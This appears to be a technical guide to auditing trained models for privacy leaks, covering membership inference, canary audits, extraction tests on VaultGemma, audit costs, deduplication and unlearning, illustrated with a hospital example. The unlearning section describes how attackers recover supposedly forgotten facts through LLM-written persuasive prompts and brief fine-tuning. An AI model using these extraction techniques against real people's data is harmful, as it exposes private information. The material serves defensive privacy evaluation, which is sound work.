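1. Draw a random batch, including each record with a fixed probability q.
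2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit c, scale it down to length c, so that no record can have more than a fixed influence.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σc.
5. Update the parameters with the noisy total.

A program called a privacy accountant uses q, σ and the number of steps to calculate ε and δ for the whole run. More noise gives a smaller ε but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

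In the financial news experiment, Carlini and colleagues measured an exposure of 31 without differential privacy and 1.1 with ε = 0.65. Even with ε at a billion, which guarantees nothing, the exposure was only 2.8, because clipping and a little noise had prevented memorisation.

### From an attack to a lower bound

The privacy accountant calculates an upper limit on ε, the measure of how much the model can leak. This limit holds only if the code does what the proof assumes, but the code might add too little noise or draw its batches incorrectly. An audit attacks the model and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success.

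The calculation follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of models for which the attack flags a canary as a member. When the canary is in the training data, the probability of S is the TPR, and when it isn't, the probability is the FPR. So TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the hospital plants 1,000 canaries and holds back another 1,000. Its attack flags 100 of the planted ones and 10 of the held-back ones, so the TPR is 10% and the FPR is 1%. With a negligible δ, ε appears to be at least ln(10), or about 2.3.

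But these are estimates from a limited sample. With 95% confidence overall, the true TPR could be as low as 8.2% and the true FPR as high as 1.8%, which reduces the bound to about 1.5. If the hospital had claimed ε = 1, this would be evidence that the claim was false, but it would not contradict a claim of ε = 4.

These confidence limits assume that the 2,000 results are independent, like separate coin tosses. The results aren't independent if all the canaries are tested on one model, because a single odd training run could affect hundreds of scores. The traditional solution is to train hundreds or thousands of models, some with the canary and some without, and take one result from each.

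The tester must also choose the attack's cut-off without looking at the scores used to calculate the bound. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many auditors try several cut-offs and report the highest bound, which lets luck inflate the result. In simulations where the right answer was known, bounds that should have been too high at most 5% of the time were too high up to 19.4% of the time. When the researchers reran five earlier audits that had used this shortcut, valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower, partly because those methods tend to err on the low side.

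A simple remedy is to choose the cut-off using half of the canaries and calculate the bound from the other half. The hospital should settle on its method before seeing any scores, ideally in a pre-registered protocol.

### Auditing with a single training run

Few developers can afford to train a large model hundreds of times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to get a valid bound from one run:

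1. Toss a separate fair coin for each canary to decide whether to plant it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary, for example by how much its loss fell during training.
4. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were planted and those with the lowest were not. Make no guess about those in between.
5. Count the correct guesses and find the smallest ε that could plausibly allow so many.

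Although the scores still depend on one another, the coin tosses are independent. For each canary, even if the auditor knows the model and the results of all the earlier tosses, differential privacy limits the chance of guessing the toss correctly to e^ε / (e^ε + 1). The auditor can therefore do no better overall than if each guess were independently correct with that probability, apart from a small correction for δ.

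If the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are correct, the simple estimate of ε is ln(90/10), or 2.2. With 95% confidence and a negligible δ, the lower bound on ε is about 1.6.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training examples. They obtained these bounds:

| Guaranteed ε | Audited lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
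| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The auditor in this experiment was unusually powerful, because it could observe every training step and plant artificial gradients instead of images. Steinke and colleagues also chose the number of guesses that gave the best result. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the audit with valid methods, the bound fell by 34% for the guarantee of 1 and by 13% for the guarantee of 8.

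Part of the gap between the guarantee and the bound comes from the one-run method. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method's bound falls short of the guarantee even when the private program only adds bell-curve noise to a result, however carefully the auditor chooses the settings. So a bound of 1.8 against a guarantee of 4 doesn't show that the true leak is near 1.8.

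### Better canaries for language models

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the one-run method on language models they had fine-tuned with a guarantee of ε = 4. The auditor could see only the final model's probabilities, much as an outside attacker might. They created 1,000 canaries and planted half of them, and their best audits gave a lower bound on ε of about 1. In terms of the coin toss, the best possible attack would be right at least 73% of the time according to this bound, and at most 98% of the time under the guarantee.

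The result depended heavily on the choice of canary. Developers commonly use random tokens, which seem easy to memorise because they make no sense. Panda and colleagues instead ended each canary with a new token, which they had added to the model's vocabulary and which appeared nowhere else in the training data. The model had learned nothing about this token, so training on it left a clearer trace. Across four set-ups, the average bound was 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random ones. Without differential privacy, the attack on one small model flagged 49.6% of the new-token canaries at an FPR of 1%, but only 4.2% of the random ones.

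A developer who plants only random tokens and finds little memorisation may therefore have chosen poor canaries. New tokens measure something close to the worst case, though, and no real patient's note contains one. The hospital could plant new tokens to check a privacy guarantee and invented patient notes to estimate the risk to real patients.

The number of guesses also limits the result. With 100 guesses, a δ of 10⁻⁵ and 99% confidence, the bound can't exceed 2.99 even if every guess is correct, so such an audit could never confirm that a guarantee of 4 is tight. The number of passes over the canaries matters too. Panda and colleagues got a bound of zero when the model trained on each canary only about once, and 0.91 with about ten passes. Pretraining usually goes through most text about once, so this kind of audit may well find nothing, however much the model leaks.

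### Audits that plant nothing

An auditor can't plant canaries if the model is already trained or the developer won't allow changes to the data. If the hospital used independent coin tosses to decide which patients to leave out of training, it can treat the real patients as canaries and apply the one-run method directly. Without such a random split, the auditor needs a further assumption.

Help Net Security's *New observational auditing framework takes aim at machine learning privacy leaks* describes an audit that measures leaks of labels, such as the diagnosis attached to an X-ray. After training, the auditor receives the records with some labels from the training data and others from a proxy model, which can be an earlier version of the same model. An attacker tries to pick out the training labels. The audit works only if the two kinds of label are hard to tell apart without the trained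 model. If doctors write "probable pneumonia" and the proxy model always writes "pneumonia", the attacker will succeed even when nothing has leaked. The audit also doesn't measure whether the model leaks information about the X-rays themselves.

In *PANORAMIA*, Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues train a generator on part of the training data and use it to make artificial non-members. Their attack may partly succeed by recognising artificial records, so they also train a blind baseline. The attack gives a lower bound on the leak and the generator's flaws combined, and the baseline gives a lower bound on the flaws alone. They subtract the second from the first to estimate the leak.

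Suppose the combined bound is 1.8 and the baseline's is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 1.3. If the baseline missed some differences between real and artificial records, and the generator's flaws actually account for 1.2, the attack proves a leak of only 0.6. The method therefore assumes that the baseline finds nearly all these differences, and its result is an estimate, not a guaranteed lower bound.

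*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with fixed sets of known members and non-members. For each record, the method estimates a propensity score, which is the probability that the record is a member given only its content. It then corrects for what an attacker could have guessed without the model. If a note's date alone makes it 90% likely to be a member, the odds are already 9 to 1. A model with ε = 1 could raise them to about 24 to 1, or 96%. An attack that is right 90% of the time on such notes would therefore not be evidence of a leak.

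This zero-run audit assumes that the records are independent draws, that the propensity scores are accurate, and that members and non-members overlap enough to leave some doubt about which is which. A blind classifier could almost completely separate the two groups in the Wikipedia benchmark, so the correction would leave the audit with hardly any power there. The independence assumption is also difficult for a hospital to meet, since several notes often concern the same patient. Cebere and colleagues did obtain useful bounds for an image classifier and a small language model, using artificial non-members that resembled the training data.

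### What a lower bound can prove

A valid lower bound above the guaranteed ε shows, at the stated level of confidence, that the guarantee does not hold. The code may contain a bug, the privacy accounting may rely on a false assumption, or the developer's claim may never have been true. At 95% confidence, up to one in twenty audits of a correct program will raise a false alarm, so the auditor should repeat the audit with new canaries before accusing anyone.

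Extracting a single canary can be strong evidence against a claimed privacy guarantee. If the hospital plants a random nine-digit number once and trains with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the chance that the model produces that number in a single try should be at most about 7.4 in a billion. If the model produces it on the first try, the claim is almost certainly false. The canary must be hard to guess because, as Che and colleagues prove, the protection differential privacy gives against extraction depends on how easily an attacker could guess the secret without the model. If an attacker could guess a fact correctly 10% of the time without the model, a model trained with ε = 2 could reveal it 74% of the time. The same guarantee therefore protects a phone number much better than a diagnosis, which is easier to guess.

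A lower bound that falls below the guarantee is never evidence that a model is safe. The attack may have been weak, the canaries poorly chosen or the number of guesses too small, and a better attack on the same model could give a higher bound. If a model has no formal guarantee, a lower bound of 0.1 means that it leaks at least a little, but it could leak much more.

### VaultGemma: a guarantee, a clean test and a leak

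In September 2025, Google released the weights of VaultGemma, the model pretrained with DP-SGD that Noor and colleagues later fine-tuned. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The noise at each step had a standard deviation of about 61% of the largest contribution a single sequence could make. Google used large batches of about 518,000 sequences, so the model could still learn what many sequences had in common.

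The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and a short one may share a sequence with others. If the same sequence appears twice in the training data, it counts as two units. Google gave some sources more weight than others and could sample a single document up to seven times.

Google tested the model for discoverable extraction on about a million passages sampled uniformly across its data sources. Using the usual 50-token prefixes and suffixes, it found no exact or near matches. The same test detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy, so it can find leaks.

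Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested passages that a model was more likely to have memorised. They used 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile and whose prefix had only one continuation there. With greedy decoding, they measured these rates of exact matches:

| Model | Parameters | Exact matches |
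|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 13.6% |

VaultGemma's rate was about 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's. Some of this difference may be due to VaultGemma's smaller size. With five sampled attempts per passage, the rates rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B.

The test had no unseen passages as controls, so some matches may have been predictable text. But predictability can't explain all of them. In one example, VaultGemma correctly completed a hash, a string of characters that looks random, from its first half.

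Google's result and Diwan's are compatible because the guarantee weakens with every copy. If a dataset contains k copies of a passage and δ is 0, removing one copy can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing all k can therefore change it by a factor of at most e^(kε), so the guarantee for the passage as a whole has kε in place of ε. Che and colleagues prove that the exact limit is somewhat tighter for two or more copies. The allowance for failure, δ, also grows with each copy.

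The table applies this rule to VaultGemma's ε and δ for a string that anyone would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing, such as a random nine-digit number.

| Copies in the training data | kε | Highest chance the guarantee allows of producing the string in one try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 130 million |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 49% |
| 11 | 22 | Practically no limit |

Five copies of a truly random string would therefore still have considerable protection. But five was only the minimum in the Pile, and VaultGemma was trained on a different and much larger collection of 13 trillion tokens, where text that recurs in the Pile probably appears far more often. Text that is easier to guess also loses its protection after fewer copies. By 13 copies, this simple calculation shows no guaranteed protection for any string.

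Google's result of zero is also consistent with some memorisation. Finding no memorised passages in a sample of a million suggests, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 3 in a million for passages sampled that way. If 7.6% of frequently repeated passages are extractable, the two results are compatible as long as frequently repeated passages make up fewer than about 40 in a million of the sample.

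The hospital should therefore make the patient its privacy unit. If it trains with ε = 2 per note and doctors have copied a diagnosis into ten of a woman's notes, the guarantee for that diagnosis weakens to about ε = 20. With ε = 2 per patient, the guarantee covers all her notes together, but not copies of her details in other patients' records.

Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 simple prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. In two cases, or 1%, web searches confirmed that the details belonged to real people. The researchers say this is "not calibrated evidence of memorization", because they couldn't check whether the details were in the training data. As with the email addresses in the Pile, the model may have guessed some details from common patterns.

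## What an audit costs and how to choose one for a given budget

The strongest membership test on a small X-ray classifier takes a day or two on one graphics processor. On a large language model, the same test would cost many times as much as training the model. A developer therefore has to choose tests partly by price, and should know which leaks the cheaper ones can miss.

### Where the money goes

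A simple rule gives a fair estimate of the computing cost:

cost ≈ (number of reference models × cost of training one) + cost of queries

The computing time for an audit is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, and an A100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia A100, a processor common in data centres.

In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the GPU time needed to audit 37 combinations of image classifier and dataset. LiRA with 64 reference models took between 1.8 and 95.8 A100-hours, with a median of 20.6. RMIA with two reference models took a median of 0.64 hours. The number of parameters was a poor guide to GPU time. LiRA took 5.8 hours for a classifier with 11 million parameters and 27.8 hours for one with 7 million, so a tester should time one training run before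 setting a budget.

An audit uses the same reference models for every record, so testing 60,000 patients' records costs little more than testing 600. Queries are usually a small part of the cost, but running fewer of them can weaken the test. Zarifzadeh and colleagues raised RMIA's AUC from 0.587 to 0.649 by using 250 comparison records instead of 25.

For language models, Dodd and colleagues use a standard approximation. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it over the same tokens takes 2ND. They assume that an A100 achieves 40% of its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, which gives

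A100-hours for training ≈ 6ND / (4.5 × 10¹⁷)

By this formula, training one model with a billion parameters on the usual 20 billion tokens of text takes about 280 hours. Training the 128 reference models that Hayes and colleagues used to attack such a model would take about 35,000 hours, and the attack did only slightly better than guessing. They also found diminishing returns from adding reference models. Going from one to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, going from eight to 64 raised it by 7.6%, and further doublings added almost nothing.

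Besides computing power, an auditor needs the training records, a way to tell which records belong to the same patient, and the records of a random group of patients whom the developer left out of training. Getting permission to see this data may take an outside auditor longer than running the test.

Staff time is harder to estimate, but for a small model it may well cost more than the computing. Someone has to split the data, check that the reference models train the way the real one did, and read the matches to separate patients' details from template text. Knolle and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each dataset before they trained the models for their audit.

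Delay is easier to reduce, because reference models can train at the same time. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments on seven medical datasets would take about 900 A100-hours, which is over five weeks on one A100 but less than four days on ten. The estimate covers at least 1,400 models, so each would take under 40 minutes on average.

Maricato's main extraction experiments took less than 50 GPU-hours on processors less powerful than an A100. Rental prices vary and change often, so a tester should convert hours into money at the current rate. Each dollar of hourly rent per GPU adds $900 to the cost of the medical audit and less than $50 to that of Maricato's experiments.

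### Scores that need no reference models

A training program calculates every record's loss anyway, and these losses contain clues about which records the model memorised. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024), Pollock, Shilov and colleagues save each record's loss after every epoch, then score the record by the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of its losses. A typical photo of a frog soon has a low loss, so its score is small. The loss for a photo of an unusual frog may stay high until late in training and then drop, which gives the photo a large score and suggests that the model memorised it.

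Pollock and colleagues compared these scores with the results of LiRA, run with 256 reference models on a classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 2,435 of the images. It had flagged 92% of the 250 images with the highest scores. When they ranked the images by final loss instead, LiRA had flagged 21% of the top 250.

A list of 250 images can contain at most about a tenth of the 2,435 exposed images. Even the top 5% of scores included only 39% of the exposed images. Saving losses that the program had already calculated added no measurable time to training, and calculating them separately added about 20%.

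These scores rank records but don't show which ones are exposed. Some records will rank in the top 1% even if the model leaks nothing, and Pollock and colleagues know of no principled cut-off. The method also needs several epochs, since a text used only once in training has only one loss. The hospital could use the scores to decide which patients' records to examine more closely, but not to count how many patients are exposed.

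Dodd and colleagues estimate a model's overall exposure from its final losses. For an image classifier, they find the loss that only 0.1% of training records exceed, then calculate the share of held-back records that exceed it. A large share suggests that training has lowered the losses of difficult records, which are the ones LiRA tends to recognise. To predict LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, they multiply this share by a constant fitted on models they had already attacked.

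The typical error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for a prediction based on RMIA with two reference models. The calculation took a median of three seconds.

The error rose to 6.4 points on datasets not used to fit the constant. That is too much for a hospital that wants to know whether an attack would identify 1% of its patients or 5%. The method is better for comparing candidate models, because it ranked classifiers trained on the same dataset in nearly the same order as LiRA (rank correlations above 0.91). It gives one figure for the whole model, so it can't show which patients are exposed.

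| Method | Extra models to train | What it needs | Reported computing time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Usually 32 to 256 | Training data and a random split | 1.8 to 95.8 A100-hours with 64 models, for image classifiers | Unaffordable for large models |
| RMIA | One or two, or none if the tester downloads one | Comparison records | 0.06 to 3 A100-hours with two models, for image classifiers | With so few models, misses many of the most exposed people |
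| One-run canaries | None | Canaries planted at random before training | Little beyond the planned training run | Can find nothing even when the model leaks |
| Extraction test | None | Training text | Under 50 GPU-hours for all of Maricato's main experiments | Misses leaks that don't copy the text |
| Loss during training (Pollock and colleagues) | None | Every record's loss after each epoch | Up to about 20% more training time | Ranks records but gives no verdict |
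| Final loss (Dodd and colleagues) | None | Training records and held-back records | 0.5 to 29 seconds, for image classifiers | Gives only an average |

### A hospital classifier

If one training run for the hospital's X-ray classifier takes half an hour on one A100, LiRA takes 32 A100-hours with 64 reference models and 100 A100-hours with 200. That is little enough compute that the hospital should run LiRA first, splitting the data by patient.

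A team can train two reference models first, run RMIA with them to check that its code works, and then train the rest. The first two count towards the full set, so training them early wastes no compute.

More reference models also make each patient's AUC more precise. For a patient whom the attack can't recognise at all, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.07 with 64 reference models and 0.04 with 200, by the usual formula. Sixty-four models are enough to find patients with an AUC near 0.95, but not to distinguish an AUC of 0.55 from one of 0.6.

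The half-hour estimate is for small images. Knolle and colleagues shrank most of theirs to 64 × 64 pixels to save computing time. A 512 × 512 image has 64 times as many pixels, so training a convolutional network on images of that size would take very roughly 64 times as long. LiRA with 64 reference models would then take about 2,000 hours.

Auditing a small-image version and releasing the full-size one would be a mistake, because sharper images can expose far more patients, as they did in the skin dataset. If the hospital can't spare 2,000 hours, it could train two full-size reference models for RMIA, which would take about 64 hours, and use the losses from training to choose patients for a closer look. It still wouldn't know how many patients a better-funded attacker could recognise.

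### A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter language model for three epochs on notes containing 100 million tokens. By the formula above, one run takes about 28 A100-hours. Training two reference models for RMIA would take about 56 A100-hours, and training 64 for LiRA would take about 1,800. Fine-tuning with LoRA would take somewhat less compute.

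An extraction test should come first because it is far cheaper and measures a more direct harm. It would take about six hours to cut all the notes into 100-token passages that overlap by half and calculate the probability of each suffix.

The hospital can therefore test every patient instead of a random sample and rank them by how much of their notes the model would reproduce.

A rough membership test that uses the base model as the reference takes about six more hours. If the hospital also wants canaries, it has to plant them before fine-tuning. A thousand short invented notes would add almost nothing to the cost at that stage. Adding them later takes another 28 hours, and the audit then covers a different model.

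After all this, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the model reveals diagnoses in its own words. The test that Ronaghi and colleagues designed for this would mostly require staff time. The hospital also wouldn't know what the base model leaks from its original training data.

### A large model trained from scratch

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives about 14 million A100-hours. Training a single reference model would double the compute used for training. Even running the finished model once over all its training data would take a third as much compute as training it.

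Extraction on a sample is the affordable test. Scoring a million 100-token passages would take about 31 A100-hours, a tiny fraction of the compute used for training. The developer should start with this test and include heavily repeated text and documents with contact details in the sample.

Before training, the developer should plant canaries and hold back a random set of documents, since neither is possible afterwards. Both cost very little.

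Nobody would then know which people a strong membership attack could recognise. The developer could attack a smaller model trained on similar data, but Hayes and colleagues found no simple trend for predicting a larger model's result. The estimate from final losses isn't a proven substitute either, because Dodd and colleagues checked it against LiRA only for language models with up to about a billion parameters, and against RMIA only up to 2.8 billion.

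### Tools

Maricato's leakit is probably the easiest place to start with a language model, because it requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. A tester who pays per answer can save money by using longer prefixes. In one of Maricato's tests, about eight samples with a 16-token prefix were enough to reach 90% of the margin between training text and unseen text that 32 samples gave. With a 64-token prefix, one sample was enough.

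Meta's open-source library PrivacyGuard covers more methods (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025). It includes LiRA, RMIA, extraction tests that calculate the probability of a suffix, and an improved version of the one-run canary analysis. It also has a membership attack that needs less compute because it trains no extra models.

To calculate an "empirical epsilon", the library's standard analysis tries many cut-offs, finds the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each, and reports the highest. That figure may suit a developer who wants a cautious warning, but it isn't a valid lower bound, so it can't show that a developer has broken a privacy guarantee. The one-run analysis is safer if the tester fixes the number of guesses in advance, but in the library's worked example, Melis and colleagues instead choose the number that gives the highest result.

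Zarifzadeh and colleagues published their code for RMIA in ML Privacy Meter, another open-source library. Melis and colleagues also discuss DP-Auditorium, which tests differentially private programs for bugs by running them tens of times on carefully chosen datasets. They consider this impractical for auditing the training of a real model, but a developer could use it on a small piece of code, such as the function that adds the noise.

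### Who can pay, and what a cheap test misses

Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attack is disproportionate if it costs as much as training the target model. This argument is strong when the model took 14 million GPU-hours to train, but weak when it is a classifier that took 20 minutes. An insurer could easily afford 64 such runs, and an attacker who downloads a reference model pays nothing to train it.

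The developer can usually run a test more cheaply than anyone else because it already has the data and the training code. An independent auditor of a large model can pay for extraction tests but depends on the developer for canaries and held-back data. A small hospital may be able to afford a test but have nobody on its staff who can run it.

Pollock and colleagues ran several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, so their results show what a smaller budget misses. The hours in the table are estimates based on timings by Dodd and colleagues for the same type of classifier. They are probably too high, because the models in Dodd's study were trained for twice as many epochs.

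| Test | Reference models | A100-hours | AUC | Members flagged at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss cut-off | 0 | Almost none | 0.61 | 0.0% |
| RMIA | 2 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 2.6% |
| LiRA | 16 | 6 | 0.69 | 4.6% |
| LiRA | 64 | 22 | 0.73 | 6.6% |
| LiRA | 256 | 89 | 0.74 | 9.7% |

A developer who ran only the loss cut-off would report that an attacker could confidently recognise almost none of the training images, but the most expensive test flagged more than 2,400 of the 25,000. The developer would not have learned this from the AUC, which rises only from 0.61 to 0.74 between the two tests, while the share of images flagged rises from almost none to nearly a tenth.

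A quick test that finds a leak is therefore a good reason to hold a model back, but passing one isn't enough to justify release. If the hospital has ten candidate classifiers, it can use the three-second estimate to discard the worst and reserve its GPU-hours for a full test of the one it means to release. Skipping the full test would save about 89 GPU-hours for a classifier like this one, but if the hospital then published the weights and someone else's full test found a leak, the hospital could not recall them.

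## Deciding whether to release: repairs, access limits and legal tests

If the hospital's audit finds a leak, it can release the model anyway, repair it and test it again, limit who may use it, or keep it in-house. The decision shouldn't depend only on the size of the leak. Some popular repairs also work less well than they seem to.

### Why no single leak rate decides the matter

A rule such as "release if a membership test flags no more than 1% of patients at an FPR of 0.1%" ignores what membership reveals about a patient. Suppose two models both score exactly 1%. One was trained on 50,000 people who had a chest X-ray at a general hospital, so the test flags 500 of them, and an attacker learns that they once had an X-ray there. The other was trained on 2,000 patients of an HIV clinic. The test flags only 20 of them, but an attacker learns that each has HIV. The second leak is surely worse,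 although it exposes far fewer people.

How long the information stays sensitive matters too. A leaked phone number becomes harmless once its owner changes it, but a diagnosis can remain sensitive for life.

A hospital that starts by running the model on its own servers can still publish the weights later, but it can't take back weights that others have already downloaded. If the audit leaves real doubt, that is a good reason to start with the servers.

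Withholding a model can also harm patients, for example if it would have helped clinics without a radiologist to spot pneumonia. The hospital should write down how much leakage it would accept before it sees the test results, because after months of work almost any leak can look tolerable.

### Cleaning the training data

The evidence for deduplication is mixed. Passages become much easier to extract as the number of copies in the training data rises, yet Maricato found no measurable benefit from deduplicating the Pile, probably because near copies and fragments remain. The hospital should therefore search for copied paragraphs within notes, because deleting whole duplicate notes will miss most of the copying.

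Deduplication can also make membership inference easier. If a record has a duplicate in the training data, the model learns its content either way, so an attacker can't tell whether the record itself was included. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) examined the five CIFAR-10 images that lost the most protection from deduplication. Removing one or two duplicates of each image raised the attack's advantage on it by 42 percentage points on average. Advantage is twice the attack's success rate minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. This result doesn't justify keeping several copies of one patient's record, because those copies enter or leave the training data together, and telling two copies from none is easier than telling one from none.

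Removing names, addresses and record numbers is cheap, and the hospital should do it whatever the audit finds. A model that never trained on names and dates of birth should reveal less when prompted with details like the appointment information Ronaghi and colleagues used. But a note about a rare disease in a village vet may identify the patient without a name. Removing names from the X-ray classifier's training data does not protect against an attacker who has the X-ray.

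### Deleting the most exposed patients

If the audit shows which patients are most exposed, the obvious repair is to delete their records and retrain the model. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They ranked its 50,000 images by how often LiRA correctly classified them as in or out of the training set, deleted the 5,000 most exposed and retrained.

Before the deletion, at an FPR of 0.01%, LiRA flagged 1.5% of all members but only 0.1% of the members among the 45,000 images that were kept. After the deletion, it flagged 0.6% of the members among those 45,000. The overall rate fell by more than half, but the rate for the remaining images rose about sixfold, which would not have happened if exposure were a fixed property of each image.

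Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because peeling off one layer of exposed records uncovers another. Their explanation is that a slightly odd image is protected by odder ones that resemble it, and stands out once they have gone. They also ruled out some duller explanations:

- **Noise.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
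- **A smaller dataset.** Deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as strong as before.
- **Spare capacity.** Perhaps the model had room to memorise new images once the old ones had gone. But when the researchers filled the gap with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled images, the remaining ones were no safer.

Deleting the images in 50 rounds of 100, with a new ranking each time, gave almost the same result as deleting them all at once.

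The effect is local. For ten images that became much more exposed, deleting only the 25 most influential neighbours of each produced more than half of the increase. A hospital patient with a rare lung disease might become recognisable because a few similar patients withdrew their consent. An attacker who could get chosen records deleted might cause this deliberately.

These experiments used small photographs, and the effect may be weaker or stronger on X-rays. Still, if the hospital retrains the model after deleting any patient's data, it needs to do a new audit, because the old one doesn't show which patients the retrained model exposes.

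### Output filters and unlearning

An output filter that blocks copied training text can protect patients from casual users of a hosted model. But the memorised text stays in the model, so the filter offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights.

Unlearning tries to remove information from the model itself, by adjusting it until it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on facts about 200 fictional authors, and four methods were then used to make it forget two of those authors. The standard measure, Forget Quality, compares the model's behaviour with that of a model that never learned about the two, and higher scores are better.

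They then attacked the models using a second language model, which wrote eight kinds of prompts, such as ones claiming to come from an academic researcher, and rewrote those that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Forget Quality | Successful attacks |
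|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 87.5% |
| NPO | Penalises answers about the forgotten authors | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | A simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible false answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Disrupts the model's internal representation of the facts | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The result for SimNPO is more troubling than the 84.3% that news coverage of this study has concentrated on. SimNPO's Forget Quality was almost perfect, yet about three quarters of the attacks still succeeded. The 84.3% came from the method that also did worst on the standard measure.

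The success rates probably exaggerate how much the models remembered. In the paper's own example, an attack recovers the birthplace of a writer named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City, which someone who had never heard of him might guess. To subtract such guesses, a tester would run the same attacks on a model that never learned about these writers. A person who checked ten answers also found that the automatic scoring had misjudged three, two of them because the model had made up a plausible but false answer. The study is therefore good evidence that standard tests can miss remaining knowledge, but weak evidence about how much remains.

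Changing the question can also recover information that a model seems to have lost. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares direct questions with questions that need several steps of reasoning. For five unlearning methods, the multi-step questions recovered more information on most of the models. For example, a model that doesn't name a patient's disease when asked directly might still answer a question about which clinic treats that patient's disease.

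An attacker with the weights can mount a stronger attack by training the model a little more. Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it had supposedly unlearned, then tested it on others that couldn't be worked out from them. This restored 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Similarly, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that after seeing five of the removed examples again, models treated with two of the unlearning methods relearned the removed material sooner than models retrained without it. With another method, the material didn't come back during the experiment.

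One of Deeb and Roger's four datasets, made up of random names and birthdays, is an exception. A correction in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* reports that their attack could no longer recover the birthdays after they fixed an error in the dataset. Random birthdays can't be guessed, and the model had learned them only in fine-tuning, so unlearning may work better on recently added facts than on older knowledge. That would help a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes, but the evidence comes from only one dataset.

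TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory* describes a more promising method from the University of Maryland, which uses versions of the model saved during training to calculate what to subtract. It removed the targeted information in tests on fictional biographies and copyrighted books. One of those tests used the same set of fictional authors as Gupta and colleagues' study, in which models that scored well could still reveal the information under determined questioning.

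The hospital has little need to risk unlearning, because by the earlier estimates it can retrain its classifier in half an hour and its report-writing model in about 28 hours. Unlearning is attractive when retraining would take millions of GPU-hours. The hospital should retrain without the records and run the audit again.

### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits the exposure of everyone in the training data at once, so it avoids the onion effect. If the privacy unit is the patient and δ is negligible, the limit on the share of guesses an attacker can get right, e^ε / (e^ε + 1), is also the highest AUC that any membership attack can reach for any patient. To guarantee that no patient's AUC reaches 0.95, the hospital needs an ε below ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9.

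Training with differential privacy reduces accuracy. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on more than 190,000 chest X-rays. They measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier scored an X-ray with a given finding above one without it. This was about 0.90 with ordinary training and 0.87 with ε near 8. The average loss was modest, but they saw signs that accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses. An ε of 8 is also much too large to guarantee the limit of 0.95, and a smaller ε would reduce accuracy further.

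Differential privacy can greatly reduce a language model's accuracy. VaultGemma, which was trained with it, correctly answered about 11% of the questions in a standard trivia test, against about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without it. The gap was smaller in a test of everyday physical reasoning, at 68% against 74%. The two models differ in other ways, but differential privacy could plausibly produce this pattern. It is designed to weaken the influence of any few documents, and a trivia answer may depend on only a few, while everyday reasoning draws on many examples. A hospital should therefore test a model trained this way on rare diseases before relying on its average score.

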